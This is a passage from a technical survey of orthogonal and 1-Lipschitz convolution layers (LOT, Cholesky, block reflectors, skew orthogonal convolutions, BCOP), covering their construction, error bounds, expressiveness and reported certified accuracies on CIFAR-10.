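Z_j converges to M^(−1/2) if I − M has spectral norm below 1. Xu and colleagues ensure this by first dividing V by the square root of the Frobenius norm of VV*, which does not change Q.

Each step replaces every singular value s of the approximate Q with

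s(3 − s²)/2.

A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999 over four steps. For small s, each step multiplies it by only about 1.5, so a singular value of 0.001 is still about 0.06 after ten steps, the number Xu and colleagues use. After the rescaling, no singular value exceeds 1, and the formula keeps them all at or below 1. Stopping early can therefore make the layer shrink some directions but, apart from rounding errors, cannot make it stretch any.

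Xu and colleagues' test is consistent with this. In a 20-layer network, the largest singular value of every LOT layer stayed below 1 and was above 0.9999 after eight steps. This shows that the layers satisfy the norm bound but not that they are orthogonal, because the smallest singular values converge last and the test did not include them.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* that LOT loses orthogonality, even in 64-bit arithmetic, when V is ill-conditioned, meaning that its singular values differ greatly in size. Replacing the identity initialization with a standard random one was enough to make the layer non-orthogonal. Random square matrices with many channels usually have some singular values far smaller than the largest, and ten steps of the iteration cannot bring the small ones up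 to 1. Xu and colleagues also saw the iteration become unstable when they ran many steps in 32-bit arithmetic, so they compute the final matrices once in 64-bit arithmetic after training.

### Cholesky orthogonalization

A Cholesky factorization orthogonalizes a matrix without iterating to convergence. Hu, Leino and colleagues introduced this method for dense layers in *A recipe for improved certifiable robustness* (2024), and Lai and colleagues describe it as a QR decomposition of the weight matrix. The idea is to find the lower triangular matrix L with positive diagonal entries for which

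LL* = VV*, and then set Q = L⁻¹V.

The rows of Q are orthonormal because QQ* = L⁻¹(LL*)(L*)⁻¹ = I. The method is equivalent to scaling the first row to length 1, then taking each later row in order, subtracting its projection onto the rows above, and scaling what remains to length 1.

If V has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), which point at 45° and 90°, Cholesky leaves the first row at 45° and moves the second to 135°. LOT moves both, to 26.6° and 116.6°. Cholesky gives priority to the early rows, while LOT finds the orthogonal matrix closest to V.

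Like LOT, the Cholesky map returns V when V is already orthogonal, so it can produce every orthogonal matrix. It is also undefined when V is singular. The factorization takes a fixed number of operations, but forming VV* squares the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values, so, as with LOT, the result is less accurate when V is ill-conditioned. Lai and colleagues also used Cholesky on the frequency matrices in a comparison of convolutional layers.

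### Block reflectors

Lai and colleagues' own layer, the block reflector orthogonal layer (BRO), uses a tall matrix V with c rows and r < c columns at each frequency:

Q = I − 2V(V*V)⁻¹V*.

The matrix V(V*V)⁻¹V* projects a vector onto the space spanned by the columns of V, so Q = I − 2V(V*V)⁻¹V* reverses the part of the vector inside that space and keeps the rest. When r = 1, Q is the reflection used in the Householder activation. In general, Q has r eigenvalues equal to −1 and c − r equal to +1. Squaring Q gives the identity, so each BRO layer is its own inverse. Computing Q requires inverting only the r×r matrix V*V.

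One BRO layer can therefore represent only a small part of the orthogonal matrices. In two dimensions, a reflector with r = 1 gives the reflections and one with r = 2 gives only the half-turn. The Cayley transform gives every rotation except the half-turn, so the two maps share no 2×2 matrix.

Applying a BRO layer twice restores its input, so the layer cannot rotate two channels by a quarter-turn, cycle three channels, or shift an image more than two pixels wide by one pixel. In a BRO convolution, the filter from channel 1 to channel 2 is always the mirror image of the filter from channel 2 to channel 1.

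A square V would be useless, because Q would equal −I whatever V contains. Q depends only on the space spanned by V's columns, and an r-dimensional subspace of a c-dimensional space has r(c − r) degrees of freedom, a number that is largest at r = c/2. With 64 channels and real matrices, the maximum is 1,024 degrees of freedom, compared with 2,016 for all orthogonal matrices.

Several BRO layers can make up for the limits of one. Two reflections in a row give a rotation by twice the angle between their mirror planes, although the activation between layers keeps them from combining this simply in a network. The evidence that these limits do little harm is empirical. When Lai and colleagues swapped different layers into the same architecture, the BRO network had slightly better certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 than the networks with Cayley, LOT or Cholesky layers. However, memory limits forced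 the other networks to use fewer layers, which favoured BRO.

When the numbers of input and output channels differ, Lai and colleagues build Q for the larger number and keep only the rows and columns they need, which leaves a semi-orthogonal matrix.

Lai and colleagues prove that BRO is orthogonal. The formula is exact, so it has no error from truncating an iteration. Rounding can still matter, because V*V may be close to singular at some frequency, and the formula then divides by very small numbers.

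### Kernels as wide as the image

None of these maps keeps the kernel small, because the inverse of a short kernel is generally long. A 3×3 trainable kernel usually becomes an orthogonal kernel that covers the whole image. Trockman and Kolter count this as an advantage, because the layer can learn the effective size of its kernel. It also means that a larger trainable kernel adds no run time. In their experiments, widening the trainable kernel to 5×5 improved accuracy, while 7×7 and 9×9 were slightly worse.

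The effective kernel depends on the image size. For the kernel with the single weight 1/3, the Cayley procedure gives (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) for three positions and (9/13, −6/13, 4/13, 6/13) for four. Both are orthogonal, but they differ, so changing the image size changes the function the network computes.

A kernel stored for one input size is generally not orthogonal on another. For example, the kernel (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) is orthogonal under circular convolution on three positions, but on four it enlarges the alternating signal (1, −1, 1, −1) by a factor of 5/3. A certificate based on a Lipschitz constant of 1 would then be false. Using the network on a new image size therefore requires recomputing Q(θ) at the new frequencies.

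Yu, Li and colleagues introduced the explicitly constructed orthogonal convolution (ECO) in 2022. It also works with the singular values of the whole layer, and Lai and colleagues describe it as forcing all of them to be 1. ECO keeps the number of weights small by using a dilated convolution, whose weights sit several pixels apart. If k weights sit n/k positions apart on a ring of n positions, the frequency matrix takes only k distinct values, however large n is. In two dimensions, a 4×4 kernel on a 32×32 image needs only 16 unitary matrices, instead of one for each of the 1,024 frequencies. The drawback is that each output combines pixels spread across the whole image, eight apart in this example, rather than neighbours.

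The Fourier methods also do their matrix computations in complex numbers, and one complex multiplication takes four real multiplications. Skipping half the frequencies offsets only part of this extra computation.

Strides are another difficulty, because a layer that keeps the same number of channels but skips positions loses information and has no inverse. Trockman and Kolter first rearrange each 2×2 block of pixels into four channels, which halves the width and height without losing information, and then apply an ordinary Cayley layer.

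### Padding with zeros before a circular convolution

All these layers use circular padding. Trockman and Kolter expected little harm from this when the subject is near the centre of the image.

Xu and colleagues avoid most of the wrapping by padding the input with zeros. They apply the circular convolution to the padded image and crop the border from the output, so that what wraps around is mostly zeros. In their 20-layer network, this raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 from 61.2% to 63.5%, so wrapping does seem to lower certified accuracy even on images with centred subjects. Because the orthogonal kernel is as wide as the padded image, its outer weights can still reach across the border. Lai and colleagues, who use the same method, claim only that it reduces wrapping.

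The padded layer is no longer exactly orthogonal, because cropping the border discards whatever the convolution put there. Zero-padding and the circular convolution both preserve length. For example, a one-pixel image with value 1 is padded to (0, 1, 0), and convolving it with the kernel (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) gives (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3), which has length 1. Cropping this leaves 2/3. Real images have proportionally less border, so the loss is much smaller, and Lai and colleagues call it slight. Cropping can only shorten a vector, so the layer remains 1-Lipschitz and the certificates stay valid. In their ImageNet network, they keep the border because they found that doing so preserves useful information, and use a larger stride later to reduce the size.

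## Orthogonal convolutions from the exponential of a skew-symmetric kernel

The Cayley transform needs a matrix inverse, which generally turns a short kernel into one as wide as the image. The matrix exponential also turns skew-symmetric matrices into orthogonal ones, but it uses only products and sums, so a network can compute it with ordinary convolutions, without Fourier transforms or complex numbers.

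For a square matrix A, the exponential is the infinite sum

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …

If A is skew-symmetric, so that Aᵀ = −A, transposing each term of the exponential series gives exp(A)ᵀ = exp(−A). Because A and −A commute, exp(−A) exp(A) = exp(0) = I. The transpose of exp(A) is therefore its inverse, so exp(A) is orthogonal.

The exponential of the 2×2 matrix with rows (0, −a) and (a, 0) is the rotation by a radians. Unlike the Cayley transform, the exponential reaches the half-turn (at a = π), and its rotation angle changes at a constant rate as a varies.

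Hoogeboom, Tomczak and colleagues (2020) were the first to take the exponential of a convolution, in *The Convolution Exponential and Generalized Sylvester Flows*. They used it to build normalizing flows, which are generative models made of invertible layers. They did not need skew symmetry, because the exponential of any square matrix is invertible. Singla and Feizi (2021) added skew symmetry in *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions* to make the layer orthogonal, and called the layer SOC.

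### A kernel whose matrix is skew-symmetric

The matrix of a convolution has the entry K_cd(p) wherever it connects input channel d at position r + p to output channel c at position r. Transposing the matrix swaps the two ends of each connection, which exchanges the channels and reverses the offset. The matrix is therefore skew-symmetric exactly when

K_cd(p) = −K_dc(−p) for all channels c, d and offsets p.

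To get such a kernel from an unconstrained one, M, Singla and Feizi subtract its flipped transpose:

K_cd(p) = M_cd(p) − M_dc(−p).

With one channel, the flip rotates the kernel by 180°. If M has rows (1, 2, 0), (0, 5, 3) and (0, 0, 1), then K has rows (0, 2, 0), (−3, 0, 3) and (0, −2, 0). The centre weight of K is always zero, and the other eight form four pairs of opposite sign, so K has four degrees of freedom. With 64 channels, K has 18,400 degrees of freedom, about half the 36,864 weights in M.

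Singla and Feizi proved that this construction gives every skew-symmetric kernel of a given odd size, since setting M = K/2 returns any such kernel K. If M has even size, they add a row and a column of zeros.

The condition also works with zero padding, because a connection and its reverse either both lie inside the image or both drop out. The exact exponential is then orthogonal without wrapping around the border or cropping, unlike the Fourier layers. Singla and Feizi's proof assumes zero padding, although *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet et al., 2025) describes it as assuming circular padding. However, with zero padding the layer's effective kernel changes near the border.

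### Adding up the series

The convolution's full matrix is far too large to exponentiate directly, and Hoogeboom and colleagues avoid building it. The layer only needs exp(J)x, where J is the matrix and x the input, and this equals

x + K∗x + K∗(K∗x)/2! + K∗(K∗(K∗x))/3! + …

where ∗ means convolution. Each term is the previous one convolved with K again and divided by the next integer, so k terms take k − 1 convolutions.

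Hoogeboom and colleagues use the one-channel kernel (0.6, 0, −0.6) as an illustration, and it happens to be skew-symmetric. If the input is a long row of zeros with a single 1, the first three terms of the exponential series are, around the 1, (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), (0, −0.6, 0, 0.6, 0) and (0.18, 0, −0.36, 0, 0.18). Their sum is (0.18, −0.6, 0.64, 0.6, 0.18), which has length 1.09, while the exact result has length 1. Five terms give a length of 0.995. Each extra term also widens the layer's reach by one pixel on every side.

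### How many terms are enough

Let S_k(J) be the sum of the first k terms, counting the identity as the first. Singla and Feizi proved that

‖exp(J) − S_k(J)‖ ≤ ‖J‖^k / k!

for every skew-symmetric J. Such a matrix has only imaginary eigenvalues and its eigenvectors are orthogonal to each other, so it is enough to prove the bound for a single imaginary number λ. If p_k(λ) is the sum of the first k terms for λ, then

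e^λ − p_{k+1}(λ) = λ · ∫₀¹ (e^{tλ} − p_k(tλ)) dt.

With no terms the error is |e^λ| = 1, because λ is imaginary. If the bound holds for k terms, the integrand has size at most |λ|^k t^k / k!. Integrating this over t from 0 to 1 and multiplying by |λ| gives |λ|^(k+1)/(k+1)!, which is the bound for k + 1 terms.

The proof fails for real eigenvalues. With one term of the series and λ = 2, the error is e² − 1 ≈ 6.4, which exceeds the bound of 2. With λ = 2i, the error is about 1.7, which is within the bound. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the general kernels of Hoogeboom and colleagues.

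The bound is useful only if ‖J‖ is small. Singla and Feizi reshape the kernel into a matrix in four ways and use a theorem that ‖J‖ is at most √(hw) times the smallest of the four spectral norms, where h and w are the kernel's height and width. They divide K by that smallest norm and multiply the result by 0.7, which they chose because training converged faster with it. For a 3×3 kernel this guarantees ‖J‖ ≤ 2.1. That is small enough to keep the series short, but the theorem would be a poor way to make a network 1-Lipschitz, since a bound of 2.1 per layer grows to about 7.7 trillion over 40 layers.

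The largest ‖J‖ that Singla and Feizi measured in their trained networks was below 1.8. The bound gives these errors:

| Terms | ‖J‖ = 1 | ‖J‖ = 1.8 | ‖J‖ = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.042 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.0014 | 0.047 | 0.12 |
| 12 | 0.000000002 | 0.0000024 | 0.000015 |

They use 6 terms in training, for speed, and 12 at evaluation. The bound covers errors in direction as well as length, so the possible stretch is smaller than the table might suggest. Each eigenvalue of J is an imaginary number iθ, and the sum multiplies the length of the matching eigenvector by |p_k(iθ)|. With 6 terms and θ up to 2.1, this factor never exceeds about 1.005, and at θ = 2.1 it is about 0.98, so the vector shrinks. A stretch of 0.5% per layer could still undermine a certificate in a deep network, but with 12 terms the bound limits the stretch to 0.0015%.

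### Which orthogonal maps the layer can reach

The determinant of exp(A) is e raised to the trace of A, and a skew-symmetric matrix has trace zero, so its exponential always has determinant 1. In the dense case, the exponential gives every orthogonal matrix with determinant 1, including those with eigenvalue −1 that the Cayley transform cannot produce, but no reflections. Hoogeboom and colleagues point out that such a layer cannot learn to permute channels freely, and suggest adding a computationally light 1×1 convolution built from Householder reflections.

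SOC cannot produce every orthogonal convolution with determinant 1, although Singla and Feizi describe skew-symmetric convolutions as generators of the orthogonal matrices with determinant 1. With circular padding on an image of even width and height, a convolution has real matrices at four frequencies, and SOC gives each of them determinant 1. All SOC convolutions therefore lie in the same one of the 16 disconnected sets as Cayley convolutions. The two-channel convolution built from the projection A in the first section lies outside this set, because its matrix at the alternating frequency swaps the two channels and has determinant −1. Swapping two outputs that MaxMin sorts together doesn't affect the sorted result, but it flips the sign of all four determinants, so it accounts for only one of the 15 missing sets.

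The norm scaling restricts the layer further. With ‖J‖ ≤ 2.1, no direction turns by more than 2.1 radians, or about 120°. A limit of π would not restrict the exponentials of general skew-symmetric matrices. Singla and Feizi proved that every such matrix has the same exponential as one of norm at most π, because adding a full turn to an angle gives the same rotation. But the matrix with the smaller norm may not be the matrix of a convolution, or may need a much larger kernel. They left open how to parameterize all the layers that skew-symmetric kernels can produce while keeping the norm small.

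### Unequal channels, strides and the skip connection

A skew-symmetric matrix is square, so SOC builds its kernel for the larger of the input and output channel counts. If the layer has fewer output channels than input channels, SOC computes the full set of outputs and keeps only the first ones. If it has more, SOC first adds channels of zeros to the input. Either way, the resulting layer is semi-orthogonal, up to the truncation error.

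For a stride of 2, Singla and Feizi rearrange each 2×2 block of pixels into four channels, as Trockman and Kolter do. This makes the kernel much larger. In Singla and Feizi's networks, a stride-2 layer from 32 to 64 channels first turns the 32 channels into 128. It then applies a 128-channel kernel with 147,456 weights, about half of them redundant, and discards 64 of the 128 output channels. An ordinary 3×3 strided convolution would need 18,432 weights.

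The first term of the series is the input itself, so every SOC layer contains a skip connection, like the ones that make ordinary residual networks easier to train. The norm scaling prevents K from shrinking towards zero, so the layer does not start out as the identity. Xu and colleagues had to add a skip connection to LOT by averaging each layer's input and output, which shortened some vectors. In SOC, the term K∗x is always perpendicular to x, so adding it alone would lengthen the vector, but the rest of the series brings the length back to that of the input.

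The evidence that SOC's built-in skip connection helps is indirect. In a 40-layer network without other skip connections, SOC's ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 11.5 percentage points higher than that of BCOP, the block-convolution layer of Li and colleagues. The lead was only 1.9 points in ResNet-18 and 0.7 points in ResNet-34, which have skip connections of their own. Singla and Feizi conjecture that the gap shrinks because gradients can flow around the convolutions in these networks. That would fit with the built-in skip connection being an advantage, but SOC and BCOP also differ in other ways, and no experiment removed the skip connection alone.

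### Cheaper gradients

Repeated convolution makes training slow. If the forward pass uses k convolutions, backpropagation uses k more to carry the gradient back to the input, and also computes a weight gradient at each of the k steps. Singla and Feizi (2022), in *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness*, replaced these k weight gradients with one.

Their approximation is easiest to see if the exponential is a steady motion that carries x to exp(A)x in one unit of time. A small change to A acts at every moment of the motion. If g is the gradient at the layer's output, the exact gradient for an unconstrained A is therefore an average over time:

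∫₀¹ (e^{−sA}g)(e^{(1−s)A}x)ᵀ ds.

Singla and Feizi's formula in effect multiplies the average of the first factor by the average of the second, instead of averaging their products, and keeps the skew-symmetric part. Computing the forward and backward sums already produces both averages. To leading order, the approximation omits (Ag)(Ax)ᵀ/12, which is small unless ‖A‖ is large. The inexact gradient can change what the network learns, but it does not affect whether the layers are orthogonal.

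The time per epoch on CIFAR-10 fell from 30.6 to 25.3 seconds (17%) with 6 SOC layers and from 156 to 106 seconds (32%) with 41. The saving can't approach a factor of k, because the forward convolutions and the ones that carry the gradient back to the input remain. Singla and Feizi report almost no loss of accuracy, but their comparison of epoch times doesn't isolate this effect, since the faster networks also had a different last layer and different pooling, and were more accurate.

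### One explicit kernel

Boissin and colleagues, whose Orthogonium is a software library of 1-Lipschitz layers, compute the exponential of the kernel instead of applying the series to each input. They merge the repeated convolutions by block convolution, the operation that combines two successive kernels into one:

E = I + K + (K⊛K)/2! + (K⊛K⊛K)/3! + …

Here ⊛ is block convolution and I is the kernel that leaves its input unchanged. The layer computes E once per weight update, which takes the same amount of computation for any batch size, and then applies a single convolution to the images.

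The main benefit of an explicit kernel is lower memory use. Backpropagation through the original layer stores one set of activations for every convolution in the series. For a batch of 256 images with 64 channels and 32×32 positions, each set takes about 67 megabytes in 32-bit numbers, so a 6-term layer with five convolutions stores about 335 megabytes. With an explicit kernel, the layer stores one set regardless of the number of terms, which leaves room for larger networks and batches.

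The gain in speed is smaller because the merged kernel is larger. Six terms of the exponential series for a 3×3 kernel give an 11×11 kernel with 121 weights per pair of channels, whereas five 3×3 convolutions use 45, so the single convolution does more arithmetic. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures*, which proposed the explicit kernel earlier, notes that convolution software is optimized for small kernels on large images.

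Using fewer terms helps with both problems. Boissin and colleagues rescaled the kernel as in almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) instead of using reshaped norms, and report that 3 to 4 iterations then suffice instead of 6. The truncation bound makes this plausible. If the rescaling keeps ‖J‖ at or below 1, as it does in AOL layers, four terms have an error of at most 0.042, about the same as six terms at ‖J‖ = 1.8. The merged kernel also shrinks to 7×7. However, no direction can then turn by more than 1 radian (57°) in one layer.

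With zero padding, the explicit kernel does not compute quite the same function as the original series, because the series drops whatever crosses the border after each convolution, while the explicit kernel drops it only once, at the end. On a signal with two positions, the full series with kernel (0.6, 0, −0.6) turns (1, 0) into (0.83, 0.56), which has length 1, but the explicit kernel gives (0.67, 0.50), which has length 0.84. As with the cropped Fourier layers, the loss happens only near the border and can only shorten a vector.

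## Orthogonal kernels of small size built by block convolution

Fourier layers produce kernels as wide as the image, and merging the terms of the skew-symmetric exponential gives kernels of 7×7 or 11×11. One can instead build an orthogonal 3×3 kernel by merging smaller kernels that are orthogonal by design. The layer then runs as one ordinary convolution and, unlike a Fourier layer with stored weights, stays orthogonal on images of any size.

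### Merging two kernels

Collect a one-dimensional kernel's weights at offset p into a matrix K(p), with one row per output channel and one column per input channel. If a layer applies a kernel A and then a kernel B, its output at position r is the sum of B(q)A(p)x(r + p + q) over all p and q. Grouping the terms by their total offset gives a single kernel that does the work of both:

(B ⊛ A)(p) = Σ_q B(q) · A(p − q),

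where entries outside the window count as zero. This is block convolution. It is an ordinary convolution of two sequences, except that it multiplies matrices instead of numbers, so the order of A and B matters. Kernels of widths a and b merge into one of width a + b − 1. In two dimensions the formula is the same, with a pair of offsets in place of p.

The rest of this construction assumes circular padding, which makes the full matrix of B ⊛ A the product of the full matrices of B and A. The block convolution of two orthogonal kernels is therefore orthogonal.

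Merging two semi-orthogonal kernels gives another of the same type if their full matrices both have orthonormal rows or both have orthonormal columns. If one has orthonormal rows and the other has orthonormal columns, the result may not be semi-orthogonal. For example, suppose the first layer copies its single input channel into the first of two channels, and the second layer outputs only the second channel. The first matrix has orthonormal columns and the second has orthonormal rows, but the output is always zero.

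### A two-tap kernel from a projection

The smallest useful building block has two taps, which is the signal-processing term for weight positions. Let P be an orthogonal projection, a matrix with P = P² = Pᵀ. It splits each vector of channel values x into a part Px that lies in some subspace and a part (I − P)x perpendicular to it. The kernel [P, I − P] computes

y(r) = P·x(r) + (I − P)·x(r + 1).

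The two terms are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras ‖y(r)‖² = ‖P·x(r)‖² + ‖(I − P)·x(r + 1)‖². When we sum over all positions, each input vector x(r) contributes ‖P·x(r)‖² and ‖(I − P)·x(r)‖² once each, and these add up to ‖x(r)‖². The layer therefore preserves length, and since its matrix is square, it is orthogonal.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with two channels and a P that projects onto the first, so the first channel stays in place and the second moves by one position. The kernel for any other projection rotates the channels, shifts some of them by one position, and rotates back. The rank of P is the number of channels that stay in place. The two-channel kernel from the first section, whose projection has all entries equal to 1/2, leaves the sum of the two channels in place and shifts their difference. Hu and colleagues' shift-based network also uses shifts and orthogonal channel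 mixing, but doesn't merge them into a kernel.

Merging [P₁, I − P₁] with [P₂, I − P₂] gives a kernel with three taps:

P₁P₂, P₁(I − P₂) + (I − P₁)P₂, (I − P₁)(I − P₂).

If P₁ projects onto the first channel and P₂ has all entries 1/2, the outputs are

y₁(r) = ½·[x₁(r) + x₁(r+1) + x₂(r) − x₂(r+1)],

y₂(r) = ½·[x₁(r+1) − x₁(r+2) + x₂(r+1) + x₂(r+2)].

Each output now combines neighbouring positions and both channels. Its four weights, each ±½, form a vector of length 1, and the rows of the full matrix are perpendicular to each other.

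### The BCOP algorithm

Xiao and colleagues extended the construction to two dimensions in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* (2018), but they used orthogonal kernels only as starting weights. Li and colleagues made it a trainable layer, the block convolution orthogonal parameterization (BCOP). For a k×k kernel with c channels in and out, where c is even, the layer works in three steps:

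1. Orthogonalize an unconstrained c×c matrix to get H, which serves as a 1×1 kernel.
2. For each i from 1 to k − 1, orthogonalize the columns of two unconstrained c×(c/2) matrices to get Rᵢ and Sᵢ, and set Pᵢ = RᵢRᵢᵀ and Qᵢ = SᵢSᵢᵀ.
3. Starting from H, merge in a vertical two-tap kernel built from P₁, a horizontal one built from Q₁, then the vertical one from P₂, and so on.

RRᵀ is a projection because RᵀR = I, so (RRᵀ)(RRᵀ) = R(RᵀR)Rᵀ = RRᵀ. Each pass through the third step adds one row and one column to the kernel, which reaches k×k after k − 1 passes. The layer orthogonalizes 2k − 1 matrices in total. If the number of channels changes, H is rectangular.

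BCOP builds a 3×3 kernel with 64 channels from one 64×64 and four 64×32 matrices, regardless of image size. By comparison, a Cayley layer on a 32×32 image inverts 544 complex 64×64 matrices. Li and colleagues orthogonalize BCOP's matrices with the Björck iteration, which moves a matrix step by step towards the nearest orthogonal one. Any remaining error carries over into the projections and the kernel, and Singla and Feizi criticize BCOP for not bounding it.

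The layer has far fewer degrees of freedom than weights. In the 64-channel example, H has 2,016 degrees of freedom and each of the four projections has 1,024, so the 3×3 kernel has at most 6,112, a sixth of its 36,864 weights. Training the convolutions still improved accuracy in Li and colleagues' larger CIFAR-10 network. Certified accuracy at radius 36/255 was 27.5% when they froze the convolutions at their initial values and trained only the dense layers after them, and 58.3% when they trained the convolutions too.

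They also compared ways of bounding the norm on the task of estimating the Wasserstein distance between real photographs and generated images, where a larger estimate is better. With MaxMin activations, BCOP reached 9.91, the reshaped-and-rescaled kernel 8.95 and spectral normalization 7.39.

### Pieces that training cannot leave

A projection's eigenvalues are all 0 or 1, so its rank equals its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace changes continuously with the matrix, but the rank is a whole number, so the rank stays constant along any continuous path of projections. The c×c projections therefore fall into c + 1 separate sets, one for each rank from 0 to c.

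The same obstacle applies to the kernels. If P has rank r, the frequency matrix P + e^{iθ}(I − P) has eigenvalue 1 with multiplicity r and eigenvalue e^{iθ} with multiplicity c − r, so its determinant is e^{iθ(c − r)}. As θ runs from 0 to 2π, the determinant goes around the unit circle c − r times. Merging kernels multiplies their determinants, so the numbers of turns add. Because the total is a whole number, a small change to an orthogonal kernel of fixed width cannot alter it.

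Li and colleagues proved that in one dimension this total and the sign of det H are the only obstacles. The ranks of the individual projections don't matter separately. For two neighbouring projections, the merged kernel depends only on P₁ + P₂ and P₁P₂. If a direction v lies in the subspace of P₂ and is perpendicular to that of P₁, moving v from P₂ to P₁ leaves both the sum and the product unchanged. Kernels with lopsided ranks are therefore also kernels with balanced ranks. For width K the total can take (K − 1)c + 1 values, and with the two signs of det H this makes

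2(K − 1)c + 2

disconnected pieces, or 258 for 64 channels and width 3. With one channel and width 3 the formula gives six. These are the kernels with a single entry of 1 or −1 in one of three places, which agrees with Hu and colleagues' theorem about one-channel convolutions. For 2×2 kernels in two dimensions, Li and colleagues proved that there are at least 2(c + 1)² pieces, or 8,450 for 64 channels.

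The orthogonal kernels available to Fourier layers form only 16 connected pieces on an image of even width and height. Their Fourier transforms need to be unitary only at the sampled frequencies. The determinant may pass through zero between two samples, so the number of times it winds around zero does not constrain these kernels.

Gradient descent moves the weights in small steps and stays in the piece where it started. In BCOP, even a large step could not change the rank of a projection, because the rank is the number of columns of R, which is fixed during training. Li and colleagues set every rank to c/2, where the set of projections has the most dimensions. With these ranks, a 3×3 BCOP kernel can still reduce to H at its centre and zeros elsewhere, for example when all the projections are diagonal, P₂ = I − P₁ and Q₂ = I − Q₁. Xiao and colleagues used this kind of kernel for initialization.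 But the layer can't shift every channel one pixel off centre, because that would require the two projections in one direction to both have rank 0 or both have rank c.

Doubling the number of channels removes the barrier. A single channel can only stay (P = 1) or shift (P = 0). With a dummy channel added, staying becomes a rank-1 projection onto the first axis and shifting becomes a rank-1 projection onto the second. Rotating the projection axis gradually from the first to the second gives an orthogonal kernel at every angle.

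Li and colleagues proved the general version. Adding a diagonal block with c − r ones turns a c×c projection of rank r into a 2c×2c projection of rank c. A kernel on 2c channels whose projections all have rank c can therefore reproduce, on its first c channels, any kernel that the construction gives on c channels with any ranks. Flipping the sign of a dummy channel, if needed, gives det H the required sign. Doubling the channels quadruples the number of parameters, which Singla and Feizi list among BCOP's drawbacks.

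### Which orthogonal kernels these products reach

Li and colleagues attribute the one-dimensional construction to Kautsky and Turcajová, who showed in 1994 that it gives every orthogonal kernel of a given width. *Scaling-up Diverse Orthogonal Convolutional Networks with a Paraunitary Framework* reaches the same result by factoring paraunitary matrices, which are frequency matrices that are unitary at every point z = e^{iθ} on the unit circle.

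In one dimension, every such matrix is a product

T(z) = V(z; U₋ₘ) ⋯ V(z; U₋₁) · Q · V(z⁻¹; U₁) ⋯ V(z⁻¹; Uₙ), with V(z; U) = I − UUᵀ + UUᵀz.

Q is orthogonal. Each U has orthonormal columns, so UUᵀ is a projection, and V(z; U) is the frequency matrix of the two-tap kernel with P = I − UUᵀ. The factors in z⁻¹ shift the other way, which lets the kernel extend to both sides of its centre. Multiplying frequency matrices corresponds to merging kernels, so BCOP is a factorization of the same kind.

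A short argument shows why nothing is missing in one dimension. Let K(0), …, K(m) be an orthogonal kernel of width m + 1 with as many input as output channels. Two outputs m positions apart share only one input position, so their rows can be perpendicular only if K(m)K(0)ᵀ = 0. Let P be the projection onto the space spanned by the rows of K(0). Then K(0)(I − P) = 0 and K(m)P = 0. Merging K with the inverse of [P, I − P] gives a kernel S with

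S(p) = K(p)P + K(p + 1)(I − P).

The end entries S(−1) and S(m) are both zero, so S is an orthogonal kernel one tap shorter than K, and K = S ⊛ [P, I − P]. Repeating this step m times leaves a single orthogonal matrix.

P can have any rank in this argument, so the factorization is complete only if the number of columns of each U is free. The matrices in a trained layer have fixed shapes, so the layer, like BCOP, stays within one connected piece of the space of orthogonal convolutions. SC-Fac, the paraunitary framework's layer, computes Q and the U matrices with the matrix exponential. This covers only orthogonal matrices with determinant 1, although SC-Fac's designers chose it believing that it covered all of them. As with dense Cayley layers, the restriction does not reduce expressiveness when a MaxMin activation follows.

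In two dimensions, SC-Fac builds separable kernels, which merge a vertical one-dimensional kernel with a horizontal one, and for these it inherits the completeness of the one-dimensional case. General two-dimensional kernels are another matter. Li and colleagues give a counterexample for BCOP with two channels and a 2×2 window, where r is the row and s the column:

y₁(r, s) = ½·[x₁(r, s) + x₁(r, s+1) − x₂(r+1, s) + x₂(r+1, s+1)],

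y₂(r, s) = ½·[−x₁(r, s) + x₁(r, s+1) + x₂(r+1, s) + x₂(r+1, s+1)].

The kernel is orthogonal, but BCOP cannot produce it. If TL, TR, BL and BR are the four weight matrices of a 2×2 kernel, from top left to bottom right, orthogonality requires TL·TRᵀ + BL·BRᵀ = 0. A BCOP kernel has TL = HPQ and TR = HP(I − Q), and since Q(I − Q) = 0, it satisfies the stricter condition TL·TRᵀ = 0. In the counterexample, TL·TRᵀ is not zero, and BL·BRᵀ cancels it. The one-dimensional argument fails here because splitting off a horizontal factor requires each product to be zero, while orthogonality only guarantees that their sum is zero.

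Li and colleagues call their counterexample fairly uninteresting because it is a vertical and a horizontal factor in the opposite order from BCOP's. They left open whether allowing every order would produce all two-dimensional orthogonal kernels. The paraunitary paper's abstract claims a parameterization of any orthogonal convolution, but its discussion of earlier work cites a classical result that not all multidimensional paraunitary systems factor. That result suggests that reordering is not enough. SC-Fac also misses some kernels that BCOP can produce, since a 3×3 BCOP kernel is separable only if its inner factors, built from Q₁ and P₂, commute, and they generally do not.

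There is little evidence so far that completeness affects accuracy. SC-Fac, BCOP and Cayley layers cover quite different sets of kernels, yet their certified accuracies at radius 36/255 were 58.7%, 58.8% and 59.0% in the paraunitary paper's comparison on one plain CIFAR-10 network, with each layer type tuned separately. A single small network is a weak test, though.

### Stride, groups and dilation

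BCOP builds kernels for stride 1. To reduce the image size, Li and colleagues rearrange pixels into channels, as in the Cayley and SOC layers. This enlarges every matrix the layer must orthogonalize. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* avoids the enlargement by merging a BCOP kernel with a reshaped orthogonal kernel, although the reshaped kernel alone usually does not give an orthogonal convolution.

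The reshaped kernel fails because neighbouring windows overlap. If the stride s equals the kernel's width, each input value belongs to exactly one window, and the full matrix consists of non-overlapping copies of the reshaped matrix. Orthonormal rows in the reshaped matrix then give orthonormal rows in the full matrix. For example, the kernel (1/√2, 1/√2) stretches constant signals by √2 at stride 1, but it does not stretch any signal at stride 2, where it computes (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₃ + x₄)/√2.

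Adaptive orthogonal convolution (AOC) therefore uses

K_AOC = K_RKO ⊛ K_BCOP,

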